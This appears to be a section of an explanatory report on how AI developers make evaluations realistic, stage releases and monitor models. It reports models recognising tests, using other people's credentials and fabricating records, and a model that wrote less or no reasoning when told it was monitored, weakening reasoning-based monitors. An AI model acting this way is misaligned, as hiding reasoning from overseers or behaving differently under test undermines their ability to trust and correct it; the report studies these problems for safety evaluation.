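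### More realistic tests

Testers can make an evaluation harder to recognise by using a more realistic environment or a more realistic task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates the effects of the two using records of AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If a model is given an ordinary task from those records in the simulated environment and identifies it as a test, the cause must be the environment.

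*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes several ways to make a test environment more convincing. Testers can use the instructions and tool descriptions from a real product, or replay a real session and add the test question at the end. Anthropic has built scenarios from real internal transcripts and supported them with realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

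A model may recognise a test from the task itself, however convincing the files and tools look. Some of the most serious risks arise in high-stakes jobs that people do not yet give to AI models, so a model given such a job could reasonably suspect a test. A newer model may also notice inconsistencies that its predecessor missed, so testers have to recheck an evaluation's realism with each new model, even if the questions haven't changed.

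Tests drawn from real usage avoid many of these cues, but they are likely to miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including one. Old conversations also can't show what users will ask once a model has new abilities.

To find rare failures, OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The agents change the task after each attempt. They have found cases where models used other people's credentials or fabricated records. These searches show that a failure is possible, but they deliberately favour bad cases, so the share of attempts that produce misbehaviour is not an estimate of how often it occurs in deployment.

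OpenAI also builds tests from past failures. After incidents with a model designed for long tasks, it paused internal use of the model and wrote evaluations based on those incidents. The company says that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. If so, the tests measured something relevant to deployment, but OpenAI gives no figures, and tests built this way cannot anticipate new kinds of failure.

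Measurements of a model's internal state can show that it recognises an evaluation even when it does not say so. They generally require access to the model's weights, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not make public, so outside researchers must rely on the developers' results. The measurements may also miss some cases of recognition. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepted that its models might recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers can detect, and said it would not rely on realistic tests alone.

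### Staged release and monitoring

OpenAI now moves its most advanced models through three stages: research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. Each move to the next stage requires a safety review. Internal use provides evidence of how the model behaves in real work before the public depends on it.

OpenAI's employees, however, mostly do research and programming, so months of good behaviour by a model inside the company may be weak evidence of how it would behave in a hospital or a bank. Employees can also give a model access to powerful tools and internal systems, so a failure during internal use could still be serious.

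Developers continue to monitor models after release, but they can count only the failures their monitors detect. Safeguards that block dangerous actions also prevent developers from seeing what the model would have done next. Users are better off with these safeguards, but developers have less evidence about how the model would behave if the safeguards failed.

Many monitors depend on the model's written reasoning. Financial Express reports that GPT-6 Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when told that OpenAI was monitoring it. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, it wrote none, so a monitor could examine only its actions. According to Forkast, monitors that look only at actions were more effective on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. However, they may have less time to stop an attack, because they cannot see a plan that the model has written down but not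 yet carried out.
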